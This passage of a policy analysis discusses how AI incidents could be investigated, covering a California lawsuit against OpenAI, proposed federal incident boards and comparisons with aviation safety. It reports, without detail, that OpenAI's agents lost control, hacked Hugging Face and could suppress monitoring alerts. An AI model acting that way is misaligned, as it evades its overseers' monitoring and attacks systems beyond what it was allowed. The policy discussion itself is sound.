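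SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that critics argue companies have too much control over investigations of their own incidents, given their potential conflicts of interest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, including the instructions from engineers. Reuters reported that Senator Josh Hawley complained in September that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and demanded documents by 1 October.

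*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that companies could stop honouring a voluntary pledge. At the same hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, called for more public disclosure.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show that compulsory powers can reveal incidents a company hasn't made public. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had made about a third of the incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and the higher count doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

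The lawsuit may also discourage companies from sharing information about incidents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint uses OpenAI's own announcement that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts against the company. OpenAI replied that the suit unfairly singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The risk that companies will publish less makes voluntary disclosure an unreliable basis for learning from incidents.

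Aviation partly avoids this conflict by separating safety investigations from lawsuits. Annex 13 states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements. Two bills in Congress would apply parts of this approach to AI.

- Senator Edward Markey's bill would create an independent five-member board with subpoena powers and a duty to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also study near misses.
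- The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two members of the House introduced on 18 November, would put a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that its reviews wouldn't assign liability and that it would have no enforcement powers.

New laws could still leave out internal tests. A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It probably would not have applied to the July incident.

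A board could also arrive too late, because under the ROOT CAUSE Act its members would have to vote before starting an investigation. By then, a developer may have recycled the machines and deleted the logs. American aviation rules require the airline to preserve the wreckage and recorders from the moment of the accident until the NTSB takes custody. An AI law could place a similar duty on developers, starting when they discover an incident and covering unreleased models as well.
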